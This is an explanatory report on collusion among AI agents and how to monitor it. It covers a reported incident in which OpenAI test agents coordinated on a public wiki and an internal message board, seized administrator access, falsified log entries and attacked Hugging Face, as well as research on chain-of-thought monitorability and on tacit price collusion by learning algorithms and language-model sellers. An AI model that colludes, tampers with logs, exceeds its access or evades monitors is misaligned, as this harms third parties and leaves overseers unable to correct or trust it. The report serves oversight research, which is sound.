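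A developer, by contrast, has its agents' reasoning and actions, but can easily miss a few posts to an obscure website among the records of thousands of runs. The posts are much easier to notice on the website itself. A wiki that people edited about twice a year suddenly received thousands of edits, and its moderator was deleting pages by June. But a moderator who sees strange posts has little reason to suspect collusion between AI agents, and deleting the pages didn't stop the agents.

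Von Arx and Slade Byrd found the wiki in late August by searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. According to Mowshowitz, researchers found the message boards partly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol where it would look for such a board if it went rogue. A monitor can therefore also use the similarity between instances of one model by asking one copy what the others would do.

Volunteers were finding more sites within hours of the report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes a high school teacher's chemistry wiki with nearly 30 edits by agents, and text-sharing sites where agents traded more than 100 messages about a task on Iowa cancer statistics. Von Arx's group soon had credible signs of agents on 23 more sites, but she said they had no idea how much remained to be found. These searches worked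 because the agents wrote openly on public sites, often with OpenAI's name attached. They would be much less likely to find agents that used private sites or disguised their messages.

### What reporting would add

Investigators with both records could match a post on the wiki to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. That would help them establish whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule and whether OpenAI ended the run on June 22. They could also learn whether the tasks were part of training, which Von Arx and colleagues could not determine. If the tasks were part of training, it may have rewarded the agents for using the wiki.

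The outside investigation of the July attack did not help with this because, by Mowshowitz's account, it covered events only from June 26, four days after the agents had largely stopped posting. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes settling such matters in advance. It recommends what incident reports should include and what developers should keep and give investigators on request. It also discusses how chains of thought can help identify the cause of an incident.

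Site owners need less information. A developer could tell them which pages its agents had changed and when, so that they could save the logs and repair the damage. Site owners could also report problems to developers. DSE wiki's moderator might have done so in June if there had been somewhere to send a complaint. A contact point shared by several developers would probably work best, because a site owner often can't tell whose agents are posting, and agents from different companies can use the same public page.

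Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. This is hard to assess. OpenAI's security staff investigated an alert about unusual network activity on June 27, traced it to evaluations and let them continue, so knowing about the activity was not enough to make the company stop. Public disclosure would have added outside pressure and might have prompted other websites to look for agents, but less than two weeks remained before the attack.

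Existing rules apparently did not require OpenAI to report the case quickly. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event. Mowshowitz wants disclosure of rogue AI activity to be mandatory. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI on September 9 calling for mandatory independent audits. He also requested a list of every site and channel its agents had used to coordinate, and asked whether the outside investigators had received the wiki data. A voluntary framework leaves decisions about disclosure to OpenAI, which had already decided that this incident did not merit a separate disclosure.

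### Privacy and confidentiality

The wiki publicly logs its visitors' internet addresses. Von Arx and colleagues used those addresses to identify visits from OpenAI, but the same records could expose ordinary readers. So they published a separate copy of the data, from which they tried to remove all personal information and all human activity except the moderators' deletions. Fortune describes a similar problem at Vanderbilt University, where a public log exposed one user's access key along with the agents' queries.

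Developers also have secrets to protect, since transcripts can reveal how a company trains and tests its models. In the July investigation, OpenAI let outsiders read raw chains of thought but removed some figures from the published report to protect its intellectual property (METR, 2026). This compromise would probably work for other incidents, provided that the company doesn't also decide which weeks the investigators may examine. Publishing everything would also create a safety risk, because the wiki posts contain advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions, and future agents may be able to read it in the public copy.

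Developers may also be losing some of their ability to see what their own models are doing. Blumenthal's letter points out that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, which it launched the day before the wiki report appeared, as "less monitorable". If a model's chain of thought reveals less about the model's actions, investigators will have to rely more on the traces that agents leave on other people's websites.

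## What it takes to monitor communication between agents

Outsiders who search public websites usually find agents' messages only after other agents have used them. A developer can do better because it controls the machines its agents run on. To monitor what the agents send each other, it has to know which channels they could use, close the ones they don't need and log the rest. The messages have to be readable. There are too many for people to read, so programs have to read them, along with the agents' chains of thought, and alert someone who can stop a run.

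AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. By this standard, the agents in the July incident were fairly monitorable. They wrote openly on a server that OpenAI owned and stated their plans in their chains of thought. Even so, OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until almost eleven days after the first message on the main board.

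### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to notice the agents' activity earlier. The agents first wrote a file to the shared software service on April 20, more than three weeks before leaving the first message there. OpenAI's technical report describes four later occasions when its staff or security tools detected something unusual.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
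|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the software service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on July 7 |
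| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The last three warnings came from tools that detect intrusions and outages. These tools can reveal collusion when it causes a security problem, but they are not designed to detect agents helping each other. The responders found the message board on June 27 anyway, but the agents were taking a hacking test, so a network scan may have looked like part of their task.

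Inside OpenAI, failure to share the evidence was a bigger problem than disagreement about it. The company says the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Mowshowitz (2026) is harsher in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, and says a team saw agents using a board several times and decided not to halt the work or tell its superiors. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether the team made that choice or didn't recognise the danger. Either way, the people who restarted the tests on July 7 treated the problem as a break-in, although agents had been organising through the service for nearly eight weeks.

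### Why the message board came back

OpenAI responded to the break-in by removing a login that all the agents had shared, blocking the route they had used to become administrators, and limiting the requests they could make. The rebuild also cleared the message board as a side effect.

The rebuilt service came online early on July 6, and by about 16:00 UTC on July 8 agents were exchanging messages on it again. This was only about 19 hours after the earliest run in the investigators' records. Agents had kept their messages in files on the old board, but now they put them in folder names, which took no more access than installing software did. The service could still be used as a message board because it let one agent leave something that another could see.

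A list of channels therefore has to include every place where agents can leave visible traces, which is much harder to compile than a list of messaging tools. Greenblatt and his colleagues worked from one part of the software service, which OpenAI estimated held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through the service. Agents also left messages in other parts of the service and passed files through outside websites and Hugging Face itself. The agent that started the main board didn't know that other agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier.

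A developer can close many such channels at once by giving each agent its own copy of a service, or by letting agents read from a shared copy but not write to it. OpenAI went further and removed the software service from the research environment where the tests ran. It now also bars high-risk runs from reaching the internet, directly or through another system, although some can use a service that supplies stored web pages.

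OpenAI says communication between agents is not a problem in itself, and it trains its models to hand parts of a job to a few other agents through a tool made for this.

Agents may have learned to use unofficial channels from that same training. OpenAI found rare cases in which agents without the collaboration tool had found another way to communicate. Typically one agent left a note on a shared system, often as a reminder to itself, and another agent found it and realised that it wasn't alone on the system. OpenAI thinks the models had learned that working with others helps, and then did so where they shouldn't have. If so, the more a developer trains its agents to work in teams, the more closely it has to monitor agents that are supposed to work alone.

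If agents are supposed to work alone, a monitor can raise an alarm for any message one sends to another, regardless of its content. If agents are allowed to talk, they could collude through the official communication tool, so the monitor has to understand their messages.

### Safeguards that were not running

Before the incident, OpenAI was already using programs to monitor agents' chains of thought in many of its main training runs and in most use of coding agents by its staff, but not in the tests that led to the attack. Those tests also ran without the standard instructions that tell agents in OpenAI's products to stay within bounds, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent can carry them out.

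Some of these gaps existed because OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, and a filter that blocks hacking would have lowered the result. But a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning doesn't change its score, so the purpose of the test didn't justify leaving it off. OpenAI says its monitoring had focused on coding work rather than research.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested the safeguards that had been missing on records of the agents' actions. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the chain-of-thought monitors it was using by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In new tests with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure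 fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

That last result probably overstates how well the monitors work. For its review of the incident, OpenAI had used what it learned to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and a known incident is easier to recognise than a new one. Greenblatt and his colleagues did not check OpenAI's claim. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 the staff who knew about the message board let the test continue.

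Still, a monitor would plausibly have found something, because the agents were so explicit. One wrote in its chain of thought that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another decided that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A program reading only the board would have picked up the order but missed the doubts. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of disguising their reasoning, which was in the same transcripts.

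### Logs that people can use

The investigators found several faults in the logs. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. Greenblatt and his colleagues had to reconstruct the times of actions, and could check their method against exact times for only 20 of them. Restarts of the agents' environments had wiped parts of many transcripts. At first the investigators weren't sure that each name on the board belonged to a single agent. They could trace nearly any message to its writer only after OpenAI had given them nearly all the transcripts.

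A log also has to stay accurate when agents try to falsify it. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found falsified entries in some transcripts. Both findings may be true, because a log can correctly record what a tool returned even if an agent has rigged the tool to return something false. The rigging was visible earlier in the same transcripts, but a monitor that missed it could still be misled about what the agent did.

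Even an accurate log may be hard to read. In its first request on the main board, "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", the founder was asking for ideas on its impossible task. Other agents often understood such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks, but people needed a lot of surrounding context.

Agents also sent files by compressing them and splitting them across hundreds or thousands of entries. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489, but opened or ran far fewer. The agents may just have been saving space, but this makes monitoring as hard as if they had been hiding something.

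A developer could require messages in an official messaging tool to use plain sentences, name the sender and state a purpose, and could reject any file that the monitor can't open. This would rule out shorthand but not every hidden message, because in theory two systems that share a secret can hide messages in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor could detect them. A developer worried about this has to close channels or watch what the agents think and do as well as what they write to each other.

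### The price of reading everything

Greenblatt and his colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of OpenAI's API credits, which pay for running its models. That is roughly $300 for each of about 1,300 transcripts. This is an upper estimate of the cost per transcript, because the credits also paid for analysing the message board and for repeating work when OpenAI supplied more complete data.

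At that price, examining 20,000 runs would cost $6 million, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands in July. Routine monitoring should be much cheaper, because the investigators had their analysis agents go through the same transcripts many times with different questions, while a live monitor might read each one once. It probably makes sense to have a cheap program read everything and a more expensive one examine whatever the first flags.

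A developer that can't read every message could begin with the runs most likely to go wrong. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board if they had harder tasks or did more reasoning, both of which it can check without reading any messages. However, this approach would leave agents on easier tasks unmonitored, and they could also join a group once one exists.

### Ten thousand false alarms

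Most messages between agents are harmless, so even a good monitor's alarms can be mostly false. Suppose agents send 1,000,000 harmless messages and 100 collusive ones. A monitor that detects 90% of the collusive messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would produce 90 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

If the agents send these messages over a week, staff get about 60 alarms an hour. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, 30 people would have to be on duty at all times. They would also learn to expect every alarm to be false, and might dismiss real ones.

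A second, more careful monitor could check the flagged messages before people do. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, people would have to review 81 true alarms and 100 false ones, which is manageable. But this works only if the second monitor doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, and two instances of one model might well misjudge the same messages.

The developer can also make the monitor much less sensitive, because the monitor doesn't have to detect every message to discover a colluding group. If it detects each collusive message independently with a probability of only 3%, it still has a 95% chance of detecting at least one of the hundred. At that sensitivity, it might wrongly flag only one in 100,000 harmless messages, producing ten false alarms per million instead of 10,000.

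Large groups are therefore easier to discover than small ones. The July board carried more than 70,000 messages and files, so a monitor reading it would have had to fail an enormous number of times to miss the group. This again assumes that the failures are independent, which is doubtful because a monitor that can't understand one message in the agents' shorthand may not understand any of them. And one detected message exposes a group only if the person who reads it investigates further.

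### AI monitors that miss things or take sides

The investigators' analysis agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they made mistakes that a monitor could also make. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified entries missed some by the founder of the message board, probably because the tampering was complicated and happened in background processes.

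In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it sound harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the account, but it made the error worse by saying the account might have been too alarming, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

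Greenblatt and his colleagues saw no sign that either analysis agent had lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They also worried that a model that had itself taken part in the attack might get the idea of colluding from reading so many transcripts about collusion.

Using a model from another company would reduce this worry, although how much depends on how different the companies' models are. It would also mean sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. Safety filters could also interfere. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking interfered with the investigators' own work until OpenAI let them use the model without those filters.

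Simple programs avoid some of these problems because agents can't persuade them. The part of the software service that hosted the main board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on July 20. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. The investigators' sample suggested that fewer than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use of the service. A program that counted new folders would probably have raised an alarm without understanding their names. Such a program would be less useful against a few agents exchanging a few messages.

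### OpenAI's plan for stopping a run

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For its Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use. The monitors check the available reasoning together with the agents' actions for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards.

When a monitor finds something, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alarms go to people who are on call at all hours and can end a run. They are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, before this rule, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

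Pausing agents an hour after detection may be too slow for some purposes. On July 11, agents made Hugging Face's servers reveal private data at 04:38 UTC, and by 05:04 they had posted the company's production credentials on the message board. A pause an hour after the first success would have been too late to stop the credentials from spreading among the agents, but it could have prevented most of the attack, because the agents did not run their own commands on the servers until 16:07. OpenAI is also working on systems that would end tests automatically if the people on call don't respond.

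A fast response requires knowing who is allowed to decide. The plan sets severity levels for suspicious behaviour, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and OpenAI says it will specify who can pause a run and who can approve a restart. It is also building a tool to find and stop all runs of a given kind, which matters when thousands of agents are working at once.

Other parts of the plan aim to reduce the monitors' workload. OpenAI is isolating agents' machines more strictly, setting traps that reveal an intruder, and using its own models to look for weaknesses before agents find them. It is also training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, and rewarding them for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping.

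Mowshowitz sees some good practical measures in OpenAI's plan but thinks the company is wrong to treat the problem as mostly ordinary engineering. The plan relies heavily on the chain of thought. If an agent's reasoning no longer reveals what it is going to do, a monitor that reads all of it will still get no warning.

AISI reached similar conclusions after its own agents acted against real people in July. It paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access, added monitoring during tests, and reconsidered its test design. By October 1 it was able to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

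### How long chains of thought will stay informative

The case for relying on the chain of thought dates from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which called monitoring it a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the paper's authors. When a model reasons in human language, a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. On hard enough tasks, the model also needs the text as working memory, so it can't easily carry out a complicated plan without writing some of it down.

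Korbak and colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring a fragile opportunity because developers could lose it unintentionally. More training might make a model's reasoning harder to read, and training a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning might teach it to leave out signs of misbehavior. New kinds of models might not reason in text. They therefore recommended using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safeguards and considering how each development decision would affect the ability to monitor reasoning.

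A few months later, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) examined when a developer could base a safety case on such monitoring. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer would have to show that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe without writing down its reasoning, and would have to keep that reasoning readable or train another model to translate it.

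By December 2026 the first condition had become harder to meet. AISI tested how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing out any steps. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model AISI had tested before. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out without being told to.

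AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

Planning the July attack silently would be much harder than solving a 40-minute maths problem silently. The agents worked for days, kept track of many shared projects and tested one idea after another, and they would probably still have to write much of this down. Deciding to join a group, or not to report one, takes far less thought. Monitors may therefore become unable to detect an agent's decision to collude well before they become unable to detect the planning.

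*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which chain-of-thought monitoring can fail. The text may leave out information the monitor needs, it may contain that information in a form nobody can easily understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. A better monitor can help with wrong conclusions and perhaps with obscure text, but not with missing information.

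The same paper offers some hope, because its experiments successfully trained models to produce more informative reasoning. This worked whether or not a model's monitorability had degraded, but it is unknown whether the improvement would survive further training. Korbak and colleagues worried about rewarding reasoning that merely sounds good, so such training also has to reward reasoning that helps predict what the model does. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and Greenblatt and his colleagues suggest this may be one reason why the July agents didn't disguise theirs.

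Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that making AI more capable must not make it harder for people to scrutinise. A developer that strictly followed this principle would not release a model that had become too hard to monitor. OpenAI instead released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as less monitorable, and required more monitoring of models in its class. This approach is reasonable while a model's written reasoning still contains most of what a monitor needs, but reading more of it can't make up for reasoning that the model never writes down.

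### What monitoring costs in speed, teamwork and privacy

In response to the July incident, OpenAI paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It reported significant costs and delays to its research. Much of this came from repairing security in a hurry, so it is weak evidence of what monitoring costs once it is in place.

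Routine delays depend on whether the monitor must approve an action before the agent takes it. Waiting for approval at every step could slow down an agent that takes thousands of steps. Auto-review limits the delay by checking only actions that need special permissions. A monitor that reads everything else afterwards adds no delay, but it may discover a harmful action too late to prevent it.

Restricting agents to an official communication tool should interfere little with teamwork when the developer knows in advance which agents need to work together. It interferes more when useful help could come from outside that group. An agent trained to distrust unverified messages might ignore a correct warning that its plan would delete someone's files. The restriction is also hard to apply when agents from different companies have to deal with each other, since no one company controls the channel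 or can read both agents' reasoning.

Privacy matters less in internal tests, where most messages concern made-up tasks. Agents working for customers may discuss medical records, contracts or private letters, and a monitor has to read these to check whether they conceal anything. False alarms add to the intrusion. In the example above, staff would read 10,000 harmless messages to find 90 collusive ones, so a more accurate monitor would protect customers' privacy and save staff time.

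A developer could have programs read the logs, show people only the flagged passages and delete everything else after a few weeks, but it might then lose evidence it later needs. OpenAI had to go back to records from April and May to work out how the July message board had begun. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it would have known about the attack but not about the months of practice before it. Keeping the logs of internal tests for years and those of customers' agents for weeks would be a workable compromise, though investigators would have less evidence about customers' agents, which deal with the most people.

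## Pricing algorithms that collude without talking

A monitor that read every message would still miss what economists call tacit collusion, in which rival sellers keep prices high just by reacting to each other. This only partly fits the definition of collusion used so far, because the companies that own the pricing algorithms may welcome the result, while their customers lose. But it is the best-measured case of AI systems coordinating without exchanging messages. Rival sellers also have a standing reason to betray each other, which the agents in the July incident lacked.

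### Two algorithms that learned to punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies simple learning algorithms that set prices in a simulated market. Two identical firms sold similar products, and in every period each firm's algorithm chose one of 15 prices. Each algorithm could see both firms' prices from the previous period, but it could not send messages, and nobody told it to collude.

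The algorithms learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each kept a table of 3,375 estimates, one for the long-run profit from each price it could charge after each pair of previous prices. After each period, it adjusted one estimate using the profit it had just made. It picked prices at random at first, then more and more often picked the one with the highest estimate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the algorithms' profits on a scale where 0% is the profit under ordinary competition and 100% is what the firms would earn if a monopolist set all the prices. Across a wide range of learning settings, the algorithms averaged between 70% and 90%. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, two firms reached 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%. Two firms still reached 71% when one had a quarter of the other's costs.

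To test whether prices were high only because the algorithms had failed to learn that undercutting pays, the experimenters forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases, and it typically reduced the long-run profit of the algorithm that made it by 3–4%. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which can't punish a price cut, earned close to competitive profits.

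### How patient a cartel has to be

The theory of repeated games explains when such an arrangement can last. Let C be a seller's profit per period while both sellers keep prices high, D the one-time profit from undercutting a rival that hasn't reacted yet, and N the profit per period under ordinary competition. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's, so at δ = 0.9 a euro next period is worth 90 cents now. A seller may discount the future because it is impatient or because the market might not last.

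Suppose that after any price cut, both sellers go back to competing for good. A seller that never undercuts earns C in every period, which is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts gets D once and N from then on, which is worth

D + δN/(1 − δ).

Staying loyal is at least as good if C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and solving for δ gives

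δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With D = 18, C = 10 and N = 6, the threshold is 8/12, or about 0.67. At a weight of 0.7, continuing to collude is worth 33.3 and undercutting is worth 32, so the cartel lasts. A reward of 6 for undercutting would raise D to 24 and the threshold to 14/18, or about 0.78. At the same weight of 0.7, undercutting would then be worth 38, more than the 33.3 from colluding, and the cartel would collapse.

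The same reward would not make undercutting worthwhile for a very patient pair. At a weight of 0.95, loyalty is worth 200, and undercutting pays only if D exceeds 86. The reward would have to exceed 68, almost seven periods of cartel profit.

Delaying when sellers see each other's prices also makes collusion harder to sustain. If a rival needs k periods to notice a price cut, the cheater collects D for k periods and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N). A two-period delay raises the threshold for δ in the example from 0.67 to 0.82. Restricting what agents can see of each other can therefore weaken coordination even when they exchange no messages.

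In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, the threshold was about 0.40, and their algorithms used a weight of 0.95. Profits fell as the researchers lowered that weight, and at 0.35 they were 16% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The formula assumes that firms punish forever, but the algorithms never learned to do so. They tried random prices while learning, so a permanent punishment would soon have left them both stuck in a price war.

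### Slow learners and German petrol stations

In a typical setting, these algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, or eight years if prices changed every five minutes, though profits started to rise long before that. A company could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but much of what the algorithms learned was specific to their partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to the old level. A developer could disrupt silent coordination between agents by changing which agents work together, but it would have to keep doing so.

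In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing patterns typical of such software. Because stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in other ways, the researchers used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters to predict whether a station would adopt.

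Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two stations, they rose only if both adopted pricing algorithms. In a 2020 draft, Assad and the same colleagues estimated the average increase at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for two-station markets where both had adopted the algorithms.

The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only been better at judging what drivers would pay, a station with no competitors should have gained too, and so should a lone adopter. The researchers could not look inside the software, so they could not establish how it weakened competition, and there is no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software company did anything illegal.

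### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without long training on the task, because its training text already includes a great deal about markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent received its costs, its own recent sales and profits, both firms' recent prices, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was also an AI.

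The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions made a large difference. Agents told not to do anything that would undermine profitability earned close to monopoly profits. Agents charged noticeably less when reminded that lowering a price usually increases sales. The reminder can't have taught them anything new, since agents without it gave the right answer in 20 out of 20 tries when asked about this.

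To find out whether the notes affected prices, the experimenters rewound their runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while notes about undercutting lowered them by about as much. A monitor could therefore learn something from such notes, but it would have to search through a lot of text, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

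When the experimenters asked GPT-4 directly whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it answered that it would not, so the question would not have helped detect the collusion.

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, and prices were still well above the competitive level. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly. They also told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make collusion harder according to the formula. Prices barely changed, perhaps because the instruction didn't say how strong that preference should be. The agents also wrote about price wars more often.

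Other experiments also found coordination without communication. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises work in which language models running several firms divided up the products between them. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic process repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions to raise profits. The resulting instructions were to keep a steady discount relative to rivals and avoid ties. Collusion became more stable and carried over to markets the agents hadn't seen. A company trying to make its pricing agent more profitable could end up with such instructions by accident.

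### High prices that nobody enforces

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, doubt that most of these language models are colluding. In their view, a cartel exists only if someone would punish a member for cheating, and prices alone can't establish that. To test for punishment, they copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared the rival's response with its behavior in the original.

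Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximizing only its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. However, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only 2 of 8 sessions. Several other models seemed to anchor on numbers in their instructions. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the amounts by ten, as if the currency had changed, most of these models' prices shifted relative to the competitive and monopoly levels, which should not happen if a model is responding to the market.

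Tran and Yu also trained a small open model against different rivals. One version faced a rival that copied its last price, and learned to keep prices high but never to punish price cuts. Another faced a rival that kept undercutting it, and learned to match the cuts. The researchers then let each version play against a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned the same profits, but a 10% price cut was profitable against the version that never punished and lost money against the version that matched cuts. This enforcement was weak and appeared in only four of nine training runs.

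Their results weaken part of the earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues had found that an agent's price tends to follow its rival's previous price, and took this as a sign of reward and punishment. Tran and Yu got a similar pattern from an agent whose objective covered only the current period, so it had nothing to gain from punishing a rival. Their results do less to weaken the experiment with the replaced notes, but that experiment shows only that the agents treated price wars as a risk, not that a rival would have started one.

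Customers pay the high price whether a seller maintains it to avoid retaliation or out of habit, but the reason matters a lot to anyone trying to break up the arrangement. A seller avoiding retaliation might undercut its rivals if the reward were large enough. A seller acting out of habit is already passing up a profit, so a larger one may not change its behavior.

Reading the agents' reasoning isn't enough to tell which kind they are. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, but the open models wrote about them in up to 16% of theirs and never retaliated. Tran and Yu also cite work by Lee and Park in which monitoring the chain of thought missed collusion. Forcing a price cut is a better test, and a developer can run it more easily than a regulator because the developer can copy its own agents.

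### Differences that break up a cartel

The experiments so far mostly paired identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the agents one feature at a time, mainly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. A patient agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long horizon, while a myopic one prioritised short-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
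|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| One with full price data, one with less | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning algorithm still learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this fits the formula. The myopic agent puts too little weight on the future to resist undercutting, and an agent that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably punish a cut. More sellers make collusion harder because each one's share of the cartel's profit shrinks while the gain from undercutting stays large. If n sellers of the same product split a monopoly profit equally, and competition would leave them with nothing, the threshold is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five.

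The three-agent result fits less well, since prices rose before they fell. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely helped, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Proposals to rely on many differing AI systems therefore need to specify which differences matter, since a gap in ability may only determine which system leads.

Collusion looks more fragile in some experiments than in others. Fish and colleagues found prices above the competitive level even when the two agents had different instructions, and the four Q-learning algorithms in the 2020 study still captured more than half of the possible gain. Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Such instructions are an easy safeguard for a company that wants to compete honestly, but they don't protect against companies that are willing to collude.

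### Why cartel members confess

Competition authorities try to tempt cartel members to defect with leniency programmes. Only the first member to confess escapes its whole fine, as the truck maker MAN did.

Suppose a firm expects another 5 in profit if its cartel survives and a fine of 20 if the cartel is exposed, and the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering it unaided. If the firm is sure its partner will stay silent, keeping quiet is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5. Confessing is worth 0, so the firm keeps quiet. If it instead sees a 20% chance that its partner will confess first, the cartel's chance of surviving falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Keeping quiet is then worth 0.72 × 5 − 0.28 × 20 = −2, so confessing is better. Copies of the same algorithm that choose alike may not suspect each other in this way.

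The United States has had a leniency policy since 1978, but few firms used it until 1993, when the Justice Department made leniency automatic for the first firm to confess before an investigation began. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

More confessions could just mean more cartels. In a 2009 study of the 1993 reform, the economist Nathan Miller reasoned that if leniency both exposes existing cartels and deters new ones, discoveries should jump at first and then fall below their old level. He found that pattern, and estimated that the reform raised the detection rate by about 60% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by about as much. These estimates come from a model, because nobody can count the cartels that were never caught.

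Bigoni and colleagues reported in 2012 that leniency deterred people from forming cartels in a laboratory pricing game, but made the cartels that still formed more stable. Prices fell properly only when the experimenters paid people for reporting, instead of just sparing them the fine. A promise not to punish may also be too weak on its own for AI agents.
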